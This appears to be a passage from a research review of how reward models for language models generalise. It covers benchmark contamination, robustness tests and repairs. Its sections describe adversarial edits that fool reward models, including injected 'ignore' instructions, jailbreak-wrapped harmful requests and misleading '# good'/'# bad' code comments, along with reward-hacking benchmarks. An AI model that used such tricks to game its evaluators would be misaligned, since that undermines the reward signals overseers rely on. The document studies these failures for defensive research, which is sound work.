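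The same Llama-based reward models gave the best results when used for best-of-16 sampling. The mismatch with the language model therefore did no visible harm when the reward model only had to pick among finished answers, but it did harm when training changed the answers. Testing a reward model on another preference dataset measures only the easier task of picking among finished answers.

### When should transfer work?

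Pukdee and colleagues offer a theory of when a reward model's judgments will carry over to new pairs of answers. Suppose answer A's true score is 2 points higher than answer B's. The reward model will still rank A first if its estimate of this margin is off by less than 2. If the true margin is only 0.1, a much smaller error can reverse the order. Accuracy is therefore high when the true margins on the test pairs are large, or when the reward model estimates them precisely.

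Precision depends on connectivity, the theory's term for how comparisons link answers. Imagine four answers to a prompt, A, B, C and D, and a dataset that compares only A with B and C with D. Adding five points to the scores of C and D would leave every training margin unchanged, so we cannot tell from the dataset whether A is better than C. A single comparison between B and C would link the two pairs.

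Real reward models generalise from features of the answers, so they need not see every pair compared. The definition of connectivity allows for this. Take any two candidate scoring rules, f and g, and calculate

(average squared difference between their margins on training pairs) / (variance of f − g among test answers to the same prompt)

Connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can take. It is low when two rules agree on nearly all the training pairs but disagree on the test answers, because the training data then do not determine which rule is right.

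For example, suppose a scoring rule can use only an answer's length and whether it is correct. Let f and g be two such rules that differ only by one point in how much they reward correctness. If only 1% of training pairs contain one correct and one incorrect answer, the numerator is 0.01. If half of the test answers are correct, the denominator is 0.25, so connectivity is at most 0.04. If half of the training pairs differed in correctness, the ratio for f and g would be 2.

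The paper combines margins and connectivity in a lower limit on accuracy. For any positive number k,

accuracy ≥ P(true margin is at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

D is a constant, and complexity measures how flexible the scoring rules are relative to the amount of data. The complexity term is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so a dataset with a quarter of the connectivity would need about 16 times as many pairs for the same guarantee. This would help explain why Shen and colleagues often saw no improvement on RewardBench when they added more pairs from the same dataset.

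The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and it assumes that some available scoring rule is exactly right. In simulations with 16 items, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, which happened when the rejected answers were nearly always very bad or nearly always very good. Raising connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough, so it did not ensure good accuracy.

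#### A check on four real datasets

Pukdee and colleagues then took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets to remove differences in size. They froze a Llama chat model with 8 billion parameters, trained only a final scoring layer on each dataset, and tested the four resulting reward models on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity to the test (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
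| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, the collection of Reddit comments, has the smallest margins but transferred better than the two datasets with much lower connectivity. The researchers attribute those two datasets' low connectivity to a focus on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general requests. UltraFeedback gave the best result, with lower connectivity than SHP but larger margins.

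The theory fits this pattern, though four datasets are too few to test two explanations at once. PKU-SafeRLHF also fits poorly, because its accuracy was no lower than HH-RLHF's even though its connectivity is about a quarter as high and its margins are slightly smaller. The table also shows the margins that the reward models learned, whereas the theory concerns the true margins, which are unknown.

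For this check, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, rather than a person, relabelled the UltraFeedback test pairs, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model. It has the same Llama base as the four reward models under test, and its training data drew on Preference 700K, which contains pairs from all four datasets. UltraFeedback is the largest source in Preference 700K, so the check may have favoured the reward model trained on UltraFeedback.

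The new labels do let us separate two parts of the home advantage. In Nikulkov's grid, a model trained on UltraFeedback could benefit both from familiar prompts and answers and from having learned the preferences of the judge that labelled the test. In the check on four datasets, GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback's training pairs and the Skywork model labelled the test pairs. The home model still led the average model trained on other data by 6.4 points, compared with 9.7 in the grid. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the result suggests that a large part of UltraFeedback's home advantage comes from familiar kinds of prompts and answers.

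## Are the robustness tests built from the same material as the training data?

A reward model scores about ten points higher on held-out pairs from its own training dataset than the best model trained on another dataset. A benchmark would give some models the same advantage if it came from the same sources as popular training data. Most of the standard tests don't take their pairs from preference datasets, but they reuse one another's prompts, and some of those prompts have turned up in training data.

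### Where the tests get their prompts and answers

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, introduced RewardBench because existing preference datasets made poor tests. UltraFeedback and some other newer datasets had no test pairs, and disagreement among annotators limited accuracy on HH-RLHF to 60–70%. Most of RewardBench's pairs instead come from public tests of language models.

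This origin makes some of the pairs easier than they look. Of the 358 pairs in the chat section, 290 come from a test called AlpacaEval and compare a stronger language model's answer with a weaker one's, such as GPT-4 Turbo's with the early Alpaca model's. A reward model that recognises the stronger model's style could get these right without judging the answers. Verhoeven and colleagues found the same shortcut in PRISM.

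RewardBench originally had a fifth section of about 17,000 pairs from the test splits of HH-RLHF, SHP and two other datasets. Lambert and colleagues gave it half weight, partly because of noise, so it made up 11% of the overall score. The scores in *Skywork-Reward* leave it out. For example, ArmoRM scored 89.0 in the original paper, but its score in *Skywork-Reward* is 90.8, the average of the other four sections.

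The table lists the origins of the main tests. It relies partly on a comparison by Malik and colleagues, who marked which tests use prompts from people and which use previously unpublished prompts. M-RewardBench extends RewardBench to other languages. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MRMBench.

| Test | Source of the prompts | Source of the answers |
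|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Public tests, including AlpacaEval, MT-Bench, LLMBar, XSTest and HumanEvalPack | Mostly the same tests |
| reWordBench | RewardBench, edited | RewardBench, edited |
| M-RewardBench | RewardBench, in other languages | RewardBench, in other languages |
| RM-Bench | Public tests, many of them also in RewardBench | Language models, in several styles |
| PPE Preference | Visitors to LMArena | 20 language models |
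| PPE Correctness | Five public tests, including MATH and MMLU-Pro | Four language models |
| RMB | Real users, from published collections | Language models |
| MRMBench | PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer | PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer |
| RewardBench 2 | About 70% unpublished prompts from chatbot users | 20 language models and some people |
| RMGAP | Public tests, including WritingBench and XSTest | Seven language models |

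MRMBench is the only one of these tests built entirely from preference datasets, and it classifies single answers rather than comparing pairs. Huo and colleagues freeze the reward model and train a small classifier on its internal representation of an answer, for instance to predict whether the answer is harmful. They train the classifier on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers and test it on about 1,000 more from the same dataset's validation split.

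The researchers argue that developers rarely train on validation splits, and they say they excluded reward models known to have trained on similar data. But they tested FsfairX, whose training mixture, Preference 700K, contains pairs from both datasets. Even if that mixture included none of the test answers, training on similar prompts, answers and labels could still help FsfairX on the test.

A test made from familiar data can still be useful. Huo and colleagues compared reward models' test scores with the win rates of language models trained using them. The correlation was 0.89 for MRMBench, 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench. The RewardBench correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance.

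### Editing RewardBench in 28 ways

Wu and colleagues designed the edits in reWordBench to preserve the meaning of a pair, or at least which answer is better. Nine edits use fixed templates, such as adding a random web address. Ten imitate everyday noise, such as typos or the errors that arise when software reads a text aloud and transcribes it. The other nine target programming, mathematics or safety.

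The researchers tested ten models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. Seven were ordinary reward models that output scores, and three were language models that name the better answer. The table gives the ten models' average accuracy for eight of the edits, and the largest drop for any one model.

| Edit | Before | After | Largest drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and answers | 88% | 88% | 2 |
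| Replace letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard | 87% | 83% | 17 |
| Put the chosen answer before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 88% | 71% | 43 |
| Write the prompt in a cipher that shifts each letter by two places | 88% | 62% | 73 |
| Swap the formats of the final results in mathematics | 89% | 79% | 23 |
| Wrap a harmful request in a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around safety training | 89% | 71% | 82 |
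| Add the wrong program after the end of the right one, and vice versa | 91% | 43% | 78 |
| Mark each line of the right program "# bad" and each line of the wrong one "# good" | 91% | 32% | 86 |

The two largest average drops are in programming. The computer ignores the added comments and never reaches code placed after a program's final return statement, so neither changes what the program does. When the researchers added "# bad" to every line of both programs, most models lost little or nothing. The reward models were therefore responding to the verdicts in the comments much more than to the presence of odd comments.

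Other edits are harder to interpret, such as the one that puts the prompt in a cipher. A model that cannot read the cipher has to judge the answers without the prompt, so a drop in accuracy is reasonable. The published example also includes a false statement that each letter has moved 13 places. Most models still picked the chosen answer in about 60% to 80% of these pairs, either because they could partly decode the prompt or because they could identify the chosen answer from the answers alone.

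Two of the ten models may not have run properly, so their measured drops in accuracy are less reliable than the others. Wu and colleagues measured 79% accuracy for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model before any edits, although its developers report at least 89.9% in every section of RewardBench. Another model, QRM, got only 55% of the unedited mathematics pairs right, which is oddly low for a model at the top of the leaderboard.

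### General fragility or a good fit with RewardBench?

A drop in accuracy could mean that a reward model is fragile on any data, or that its original score was too high because its quirks happened to suit RewardBench. Wu and colleagues chose the models for their high scores on the unedited test, which makes the second explanation more likely.

The best evidence of general fragility comes from a reward model that the researchers trained themselves on HelpSteer2 rather than selecting for its RewardBench rank. Its accuracy fell by 9.2 points on safety, 16.6 on difficult chat pairs and 20.7 on reasoning. Drops this large are evidently not limited to models that top RewardBench.

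*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also found widespread fragility, using a different test. It applied ten kinds of edit to RM-Bench's chat pairs and measured the probability 26 reward models gave to the chosen answer. Translating the text into another language significantly lowered this probability for 22 of the models, and replacing words with synonyms did so for 20. The affected models came from several teams with different training data. However, RM-Bench shares many prompts with RewardBench, so familiarity with those prompts may have contributed.

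The edit most likely to reveal a fit with RewardBench is the format swap in mathematics, because in every original pair the chosen answer is the one with a box around its final result. Swapping the formats lowered the scores of Skywork's four models by 15 to 23 points, while the score of InternLM2-20B, from a series trained on 2.4 million other pairs, rose from 94% to 95%.

This doesn't prove that anyone fitted the models to RewardBench. The Skywork models may have learned to prefer boxed final results from mathematical training data, where they are common. Either way, the preference raises the models' scores on RewardBench but would not on a test without the artifact.

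Training data can also make a model look robust. With the jailbreak in the table, InternLM2-20B fell from 87% to 32%, and a 70-billion-parameter judge from Meta fell from 91% to 8%. Skywork's four models stayed between 79% and 96%. Their training data included adversarial safety prompts from WildGuardMix, which probably helped.

The choice of models limits how far these results apply. Eight of the ten models are either Skywork's own or come from works the Skywork team regards as derivatives, so the averages in the table mostly describe one family of training data. Wu and colleagues also report that the top-ranked scoring model lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits, but three of the seven scoring models started at about 92%, so a very small change could reorder them.

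### When RewardBench prompts appeared in Skywork-80K

In 2024, RewardBench's maintainers told the Skywork team that about 5,000 prompts in Skywork-80K might overlap with the benchmark's test prompts. The suspect prompts all came from magpie_ultra, whose prompts were written by a Llama model. The maintainers suspected that the model had reproduced test prompts from its own training data. Some of RewardBench's sources had also borrowed prompts from Alpaca, a widely used training dataset.

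Liu and colleagues ran the maintainers' script on their own data and two other datasets. The script looks for long sequences of words that two prompts share.

| Training dataset | Training prompts that matched | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Skywork-80K, first version | 5,402 | 673 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork-80K, cleaned version | 445 | 460 |

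The team removed the matching magpie_ultra pairs and released the rest as a second version. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the team removed 4,957 pairs, and treats the resulting benchmark score as decontaminated. But 460 of RewardBench's prompts, about 15%, still had a match in the cleaned data. Liu and colleagues think the remaining overlap is probably harmless.

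They then retrained both of their reward models on the cleaned version:

| RewardBench section | 8B, original | 8B, cleaned | 27B, original | 27B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Removing the overlap raised both averages slightly, whereas it should have lowered them if the overlap had inflated the original scores. Removing every pair with a matching prompt gave almost the same results.

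The rises are too small to show that cleaning helped. The larger model's gain in chat is one pair out of 358, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflict with RewardBench's. The stray formatting marker in magpie_ultra's rejected answers is another possible explanation, since cleaning removed about 18% of the pairs from that source. The team also used a validation set to decide when to stop the new training runs, which could have affected the scores.

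Two other comparisons also suggest that shared prompts did little to raise scores. Preference 700K matched more of RewardBench's prompts than Skywork-80K did, yet the same two base models scored only 86.9 and 88.1 after training on it. On RewardBench 2, whose prompts are mostly new, the 27-billion-parameter model trained on the original data scored 75.8 and its retrained version scored 75.3. The original model's score fell 18.0 points from RewardBench to RewardBench 2 and the retrained model's fell 19.0, whereas contamination should have made the original's drop larger.

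All of this evidence concerns shared prompts. The matching training pairs had newly written answers, which ArmoRM labeled, so a reward model could not learn from them which of RewardBench's answers was right. Training on the test answers and their labels would be much more serious contamination, and we can infer little from the Skywork case about how much it would raise a score.

### Why scores fell on RewardBench 2

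Malik and colleagues report that leading models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The new test also changed the format and the subjects, so the drop alone doesn't show how much familiarity had inflated the older scores.

On RewardBench, a model chooses between two answers, while on most of RewardBench 2 it must score the right answer above three wrong ones. If a model ranks the right answer above any single wrong one with probability p, and the three comparisons are independent, it ranks the right answer above all three with probability p³. The original Skywork model scored 0.938 on RewardBench, so the change in format alone would lower its score to 0.825, a drop of 11 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because a model that ranks the right answer above one wrong answer is more likely to rank it above the others too.

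The subjects a test covers matter at least as much. Malik and colleagues designed three parts of RewardBench 2 to improve on parts of earlier tests, and added three that test new skills. The original 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored as follows.

| RewardBench | Score | RewardBench 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult chat | 91.4 | Staying on topic | 93.2 |
| Safety | 92.0 | Safety | 94.2 |
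| Reasoning (mathematics and programming) | 96.1 | Mathematics | 70.5 |
| Chat | 95.8 | – | – |
| – | – | Spotting factual errors | 73.7 |
| – | – | Questions with several right answers | 82.6 |
| – | – | Following exact instructions | 40.3 |

The model's score rose on two of the three subjects that carried over, despite the harder format. The part on staying on topic is especially informative because its prompts had never been published. However, its wrong answers were made by having a language model answer a slightly altered version of the prompt, a method also used for RewardBench's difficult chat pairs. Evidently, new prompts don't necessarily lower a score when the wrong answers are made the same way.

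Much of the fall comes from the tests of following exact instructions, such as writing an answer without the letter u. Without those tests, the model's average would be 82.8 instead of 75.8.

Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own. They see this as a possible sign that some developers tuned their models to RewardBench, the older test. The difference could also arise because the other developers' models vary more in design, or because many of them score similarly near the top of RewardBench, which weakens any correlation.

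To measure the effect of familiarity, researchers would need to recreate RewardBench with new prompts and keep everything else the same, including the subjects, the number of answers, the models that wrote them and the labelling procedure. Wu and colleagues note that models in other fields often did worse on recreated versions of a mathematics test and the image collection ImageNet.

The new version might still be harder by accident, so the comparison should include control models whose developers never used RewardBench and whose training data don't overlap with it. If leading models lost nine points and the controls lost four, familiarity with RewardBench would account for about five of the nine. An easier first step would be to split RewardBench 2's sets of four into pairs and score those to remove the effect of the format.

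### Testing against real votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) from answers that language models had produced in ordinary use or when attempting existing tests, rather than from wrong answers made deliberately.

PPE Preference contains 16,038 votes from 6,120 LMArena visitors, with prompts in more than 121 languages. For PPE Correctness, four language models answered 2,555 questions 32 times each, and software checked the results. The researchers dropped nearly all questions that a model almost always got right or wrong. A scorer based only on length picked the correct answer 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, so a general preference for long answers does not help on PPE Correctness.

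They then checked whether the test predicts how well models perform after training with different reward models. Nine reward models each ranked 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote all the answers. The researchers used each set of rankings to train a copy of that model by DPO, put the nine copies on LMArena for six days and collected 12,190 votes. Accuracy on PPE Preference was the best predictor of the LMArena results, and PPE's overall correlation with those results was 0.77.

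RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome. The table combines the results for six of the reward models with their scores in *Skywork-Reward*.

| Reward model | RewardBench | LMArena rating of the trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias | 89.4 | 1200 |
| InternLM2-20B | 90.2 | 1173 |
| ArmoRM | 90.8 | 1189 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 92.2 | 1172 |
| Skywork, 8B | 92.5 | 1176 |
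| Skywork, 27B | 93.8 | 1173 |

The Llama model had a rating of 1178 before this training, so training with the three reward models that score highest on RewardBench brought no improvement that voters noticed. The order within the table is uncertain, because the ratings have a margin of error of about 10 points and the RewardBench scores span less than five. Even so, the results make it doubtful that an extra point or two on RewardBench reliably means a better reward model.

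PPE also benefits from sharing a source with the experiment used to validate it. Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from the same pool of LMArena conversations as PPE Preference, and LMArena visitors also judged the results. The correlation shows that predicting LMArena votes helps to train a model that LMArena visitors like, but it may not help to train one that other users like. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, the correlations for PPE Preference fell slightly and those for PPE Correctness stayed the same.

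Because the correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine reward models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The two reward models that produced the best results belong to the Athene series, which Frick and some of the other PPE researchers helped build.

LMArena votes are also available as training data, and reward models trained on them do unusually well on PPE Preference. Frick and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leakage and note that they can collect new votes at any time. New votes would keep test prompts out of existing training data, but a reward model trained on earlier votes would still be fitted to the preferences of the site's visitors.

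### Tests from 2026

*RMGAP*, released in May 2026, rewrites prompts from older tests. Its safety prompts come partly from the harmless prompts in XSTest, which also supply 250 of RewardBench's 740 safety pairs. The rewriting makes exact matches with training data less likely, but the topics are still those of the older tests.

Older tests also remain in use. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) evaluates models on RewardBench 2, RMB and JudgeBench, among others. JudgeBench's 620 pairs contain answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. A reward model that does well on these pairs may have learned to judge the typical mistakes of that generation, but developers now need it to judge answers from much stronger models.

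## Do robustness gains hold up on newer or differently collected data?

Several repairs have made reward models more accurate on tests that differ from their training data. But most of these tests reuse RewardBench's prompts, and few researchers have tested a repair on preference pairs whose prompts, answers and judges are all new.

### Repairs that add training pairs

In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues used the mismatched prompts that reveal artifacts to correct for them. They added comparisons to Preference 700K in which at least one answer came from a different prompt. An answer to the right prompt is always labeled better than an answer to another prompt, and two answers to other prompts are labeled a tie. A short answer that fits the prompt therefore often wins against a long one that doesn't, which weakens the link between length and winning. They kept only the added pairs on which an ordinary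 reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, and trained on 2.4 million examples in total.

With RRM, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on difficult chat pairs, from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. In some of the difficult chat pairs, the wrong answer responds to a slightly altered prompt. RRM also trains the model on answers borrowed from other prompts, so it may have prepared the model for this kind of test as well as reducing its reliance on artifacts.

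The researchers also used each reward model to choose training pairs for a Gemma language model. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's, RRM raised the win rate only from 41.1% to 43.3%. After a statistical adjustment for length, the win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. ODIN, an older method that separates only length from quality, reached 48.3% on the adjusted measure, a gain 78% as large as RRM's. Most of RRM's improvement therefore seems to come from controlling length, and less from its ability to handle artifacts that nobody has named. AlpacaEval is also not an independent check, because it supplied some of RewardBench's prompts.

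Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted the five style features on which they had compared reward models with people. They took pairs from Skywork-80K in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it, and kept the chosen answer as the preferred one. They then fine-tuned existing reward models on these pairs and some examples from LMArena.

The share of test pairs on which the models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Nearly all of this drop came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and rose by 4.7 for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy. People liked structured answers about as much as the original models did, so penalising structure moved the models away from human judgment.

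RewardBench scores hardly changed. The test pairs had new human judgments, but GPT-4o wrote their answers following much the same rewriting instructions it was given for the new training pairs. The models may have learned to penalise GPT-4o's way of being vague, and the experiment did not include vague answers from other writers.

### A rerun of RRM by other researchers

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is a rare case of one team testing another's fix. It compares RRM, the other team's method, with the paper's own method, Crome, and an ordinary reward model, all trained on UltraFeedback.

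Crome uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to identify the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. Gemini then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these qualities, and Crome labels the better version as chosen. Like RRM, Crome places pairs of answers after unrelated questions and labels each pair a tie.

The original reWordBench was not public at the time, so the researchers rebuilt it from its published description with some different tools, such as GPT-4o instead of a Llama model to write the paraphrases. The table gives results for two types of reward model built on the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The pairwise type reads both answers together and predicts which is better. The last column is accuracy on RewardBench minus accuracy on the edited pairs.

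| Reward model | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Rebuilt reWordBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary | 74.60% | 79.14% | 61.48% | 17.66 |
| Bradley–Terry, RRM | 74.75% | 83.46% | 65.69% | 17.77 |
| Bradley–Terry, Crome | 74.00% | 85.46% | 69.81% | 15.65 |
| Pairwise, ordinary | 74.55% | 81.22% | 59.97% | 21.25 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 75.20% | 82.54% | 64.68% | 17.86 |
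| Pairwise, Crome | 74.02% | 87.84% | 72.71% | 15.13 |

The six models have nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback (74.0% to 75.2%), but they range from 60.0% to 72.7% on the edited pairs. Researchers who tested only on the held-out pairs would have concluded that neither repair had any effect.

RRM still improved average accuracy on RewardBench in the rerun, by 1.3 and 4.3 points compared with 3.5 in the original paper, but the pattern across subjects changed. In the original experiment, which used the pairwise type, accuracy rose on safety and fell on reasoning. In the pairwise rerun, it fell by 2.8 points on safety and rose by 1.4 on reasoning. Both experiments used the same base model, so the training data may well explain the difference.

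RRM raised the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy about as much on the edited pairs as on the unedited ones, so the edits still lowered accuracy by about the same amount as they did without RRM. For the pairwise model, RRM reduced that drop by 3.4 points. These differences are rough because the two benchmarks average their pairs in different ways.

Crome reduced the loss for both types, but some of its advantage may come from Gemini's knowledge. When a smaller language model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the new pairs, Crome's lead over RRM on the edited pairs shrank from 8.0 points to 3.2. Srivastava and colleagues reasonably interpret the remaining lead as a sign that the method itself works, but more than half of the original lead depended on which model wrote the pairs.

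Outside RewardBench, the repairs made less difference. The researchers used the reward models for best-of-N sampling on WildGuardTest, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. With 32 answers to choose from, attacks succeeded on 39.4% of harmful prompts with Crome, 41.7% with RRM and 42.1% with the ordinary model. All three did worse as the number of answers grew, including Crome, whose rate was 32.2% with two answers, so the repair slowed this kind of failure but did not stop it.

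The rerun involved different people, but both teams include many Google DeepMind researchers. UltraFeedback is also the largest source in Preference 700K, and reWordBench consists of edited RewardBench pairs. The results are good evidence that RRM's average gain doesn't depend on one team's code, but weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on familiar data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which trains reward models on examples designed to fool them, also describes RRM's approach as effective.

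### Repairs that change the loss or the final layer

Wu and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for giving an answer and its paraphrase different scores. They trained on HelpSteer2, whose answers have numerical ratings, with

loss = (score − rating)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

and set α to 10. Suppose the rating is 3, the answer scores 3 and its paraphrase scores 2. The first term is 0 and the second is 10, so the model has a strong reason to bring the two scores together even though it rated the original answer perfectly.

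The penalty lowered accuracy on unedited RewardBench pairs in all four sections, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. On edited pairs, it raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.3 points in three sections but lowered it by 2.2 points in safety. The researchers suspect that safety did not benefit because HelpSteer2 has no dedicated safety pairs. However, HelpSteer2 has no dedicated programming or mathematics pairs either, and accuracy on the edited reasoning pairs still improved.

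The penalty also helped with edits other than paraphrases, and in difficult chat it helped mainly with those, even though it targeted paraphrasing. There, paraphrasing lowered the repaired model's accuracy by 6.4 points and the ordinary model's by 6.6. The other edits lowered accuracy by an average of 8.9 points for the repaired model and 17.1 for the ordinary one.

Wu and colleagues also compared the two reward models by the answers they selected from 64 candidates and by the answers language models wrote after training on such selections. The repaired model won up to 59% of these comparisons. The prompts came from RewardBench and UltraFeedback, and the judge was the same kind of Llama model that had written the training paraphrases. A test with other prompts and human judges would be more convincing.

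Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, locate the problem in the size of the network's internal numbers. A reward model's final layer computes

score = w · h

where h is the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer, and w is a list of learned weights. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores grows, and the researchers found that training makes the size of h vary too much between answers. An answer with a very large hidden state can then get an extreme score.

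Their fix, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), discourages extreme scores by adding a penalty when the scores in a training batch do not sum to zero. They tested it on familiar and new prompts, each with answers from familiar and new language models. BSR did better than the methods they compared it with in all four combinations.

This design can show whether a repair fails because of new prompts or new answers, which most comparisons between datasets cannot. It does not test the repair with new judges, because a single gold model supplies the true preferences in all four situations. If that gold model overvalues length, a repaired model with the same bias will look robust in all of them.

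Hong and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter models on data they describe as high-quality. BSR beat the ordinary loss by more than 5% on RM-Bench. A language model trained with the BSR reward model wrote answers that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The shorter answers are encouraging, but RM-Bench and AlpacaEval both share prompts with RewardBench.

*HARVE* (2026) edits the final layer of a trained reward model without further training. It uses a small set of examples, each pairing a good answer with one that exploits the reward model, to find the directions in the hidden state associated with exploitation. It then removes the part of the final layer's weights, w, that lies along those directions.

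Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, where the first measures padding and the second measures content, and w is (2, 3). A good answer with hidden state (0, 2) scores 6, and a padded one with (3, 1) scores 9. Removing the padding direction changes w to (0, 3), so the good answer still scores 6 but the padded one scores 3. If padding and useful detail share a direction in a real model, the edit will also remove some of the reward for detail.

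The researchers tested *HARVE* on eight reward models with their own benchmark, RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of exploitation. They report that it improved robustness, outperformed further training and preserved the models' general abilities. The benchmark is new, but the directions that *HARVE* removes come from selected categories of exploitation in that benchmark. Success on a kind of exploitation that contributed no examples would be stronger evidence that the gains hold up on new data.

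### When gains on RewardBench do not spread

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues made a broader check by comparing many reward models on the same tests. They found that as RewardBench scores rise from about 80 to above 90, scores on other tests may rise, fall or stay the same. Of the 24 earlier Bradley–Terry models in their full results, the table gives average scores for the six that scored below 85 on RewardBench and for the 11 that scored above 92.

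| Test | Six lower-scoring models | Eleven higher-scoring models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 82.6 | 93.7 | +11.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 53.8 | 74.0 | +20.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 57.9 | 61.1 | +3.2 |
| JudgeBench | 61.2 | 64.1 | +2.9 |
| RM-Bench | 68.2 | 70.4 | +2.2 |
| RMB | 65.0 | 65.7 | +0.7 |
| PPE Preference (LMArena votes) | 61.1 | 60.8 | −0.2 |

The higher-scoring group predicts real votes no better than the lower-scoring one, and its advantage is small on four other tests but large on RewardBench 2. The prompts in RewardBench 2 are mostly new, which suggests that the higher-scoring models learned something that carries over to unseen prompts. But several of the same researchers built both benchmarks, and the two share some methods for writing wrong answers. Two of the lower-scoring models also did very badly on RewardBench 2, and without them the difference would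 be 14.5 points.

The groups differ in more than their training data. Only the higher-scoring group contains 70-billion-parameter models, which should favour it on every test. Nine of that group's 11 models are Skywork models or derivatives, so the comparison mostly describes one family.

The team also looked at developers' attempts to improve its 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with a different loss or design. The original had the highest average over the seven tests:

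| Model | RewardBench | LMArena votes | RMB | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, second version | 94.3 | 63.6 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| LDL variant | 95.0 | 62.4 | 67.9 | 71.0 |
| QRM variant | 94.4 | 52.3 | 53.4 | 65.0 |

Both variants beat the original on RewardBench, so a developer who checked only that test would have counted each as an improvement. LDL's average is too close to the original's for the difference to mean much, but QRM's is clearly lower. Wu and colleagues also measured an oddly low score for a QRM model on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, so a problem in running these models may partly explain QRM's lower average.

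Liu and colleagues limit their claim to this series of models and say it does not cover all modifications. Their results support that caution, because whether the changes helped depends on which Skywork model serves as the baseline. Among Llama models with 8 billion parameters, URM and one QRM model averaged 69.9 and 69.5, below the first Skywork model of that size (70.1) but above the second (69.1).

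### How far the gains from new data reach

New training data brought much larger gains than these changes to loss or design. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series used the same training loss as its predecessor but scored 37 points higher, at 86.5%, on RM-Bench's hard pairs, which test resistance to an attractive style.

Even when both answers had the same style, accuracy rose 21 points, from 74.2% to 95.0%. The other 16 points of this 37-point gain are better evidence that the new model is less affected by style. Its accuracy still drops 8.5 points when the wrong answer has the more attractive style, compared with 24.9 for the older model.

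The new data also helped on tests from different sources. Accuracy on LMArena votes rose from 62.2% to 77.3%, and the RewardBench 2 score rose from 71.8 to 84.1. No other change to reward models in this section has comparable results on such varied tests. But the successor gained only about three points on *RMGAP*, which tests whether a reward model favors the style that suits a particular user.

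Language models trained with the new reward model improved too. The table gives average scores over four chatbot tests for two language models, before and after reinforcement learning with each reward model.

| Language model | Before | Older Skywork, 8B | Older Skywork, 27B | New Skywork, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2 | 31.6 | 34.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 45.9 | 49.0 | 52.3 |

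The older 8-billion-parameter reward model made the Llama model worse, while the new one improved it by 7.7 points. The team took the training prompts from its own pool of preference data, so the new reward model was probably trained on similar prompts. This may have given it an advantage over the older ones.

#### Better labels on familiar material

The new model was trained on 26 million pairs from SynPref-40M, a largely machine-written collection that the Skywork team built from Skywork-80K and other public datasets. The team estimates that information requests and programming make up 73% of the prompts and that more than 95% of the pairs are in English.

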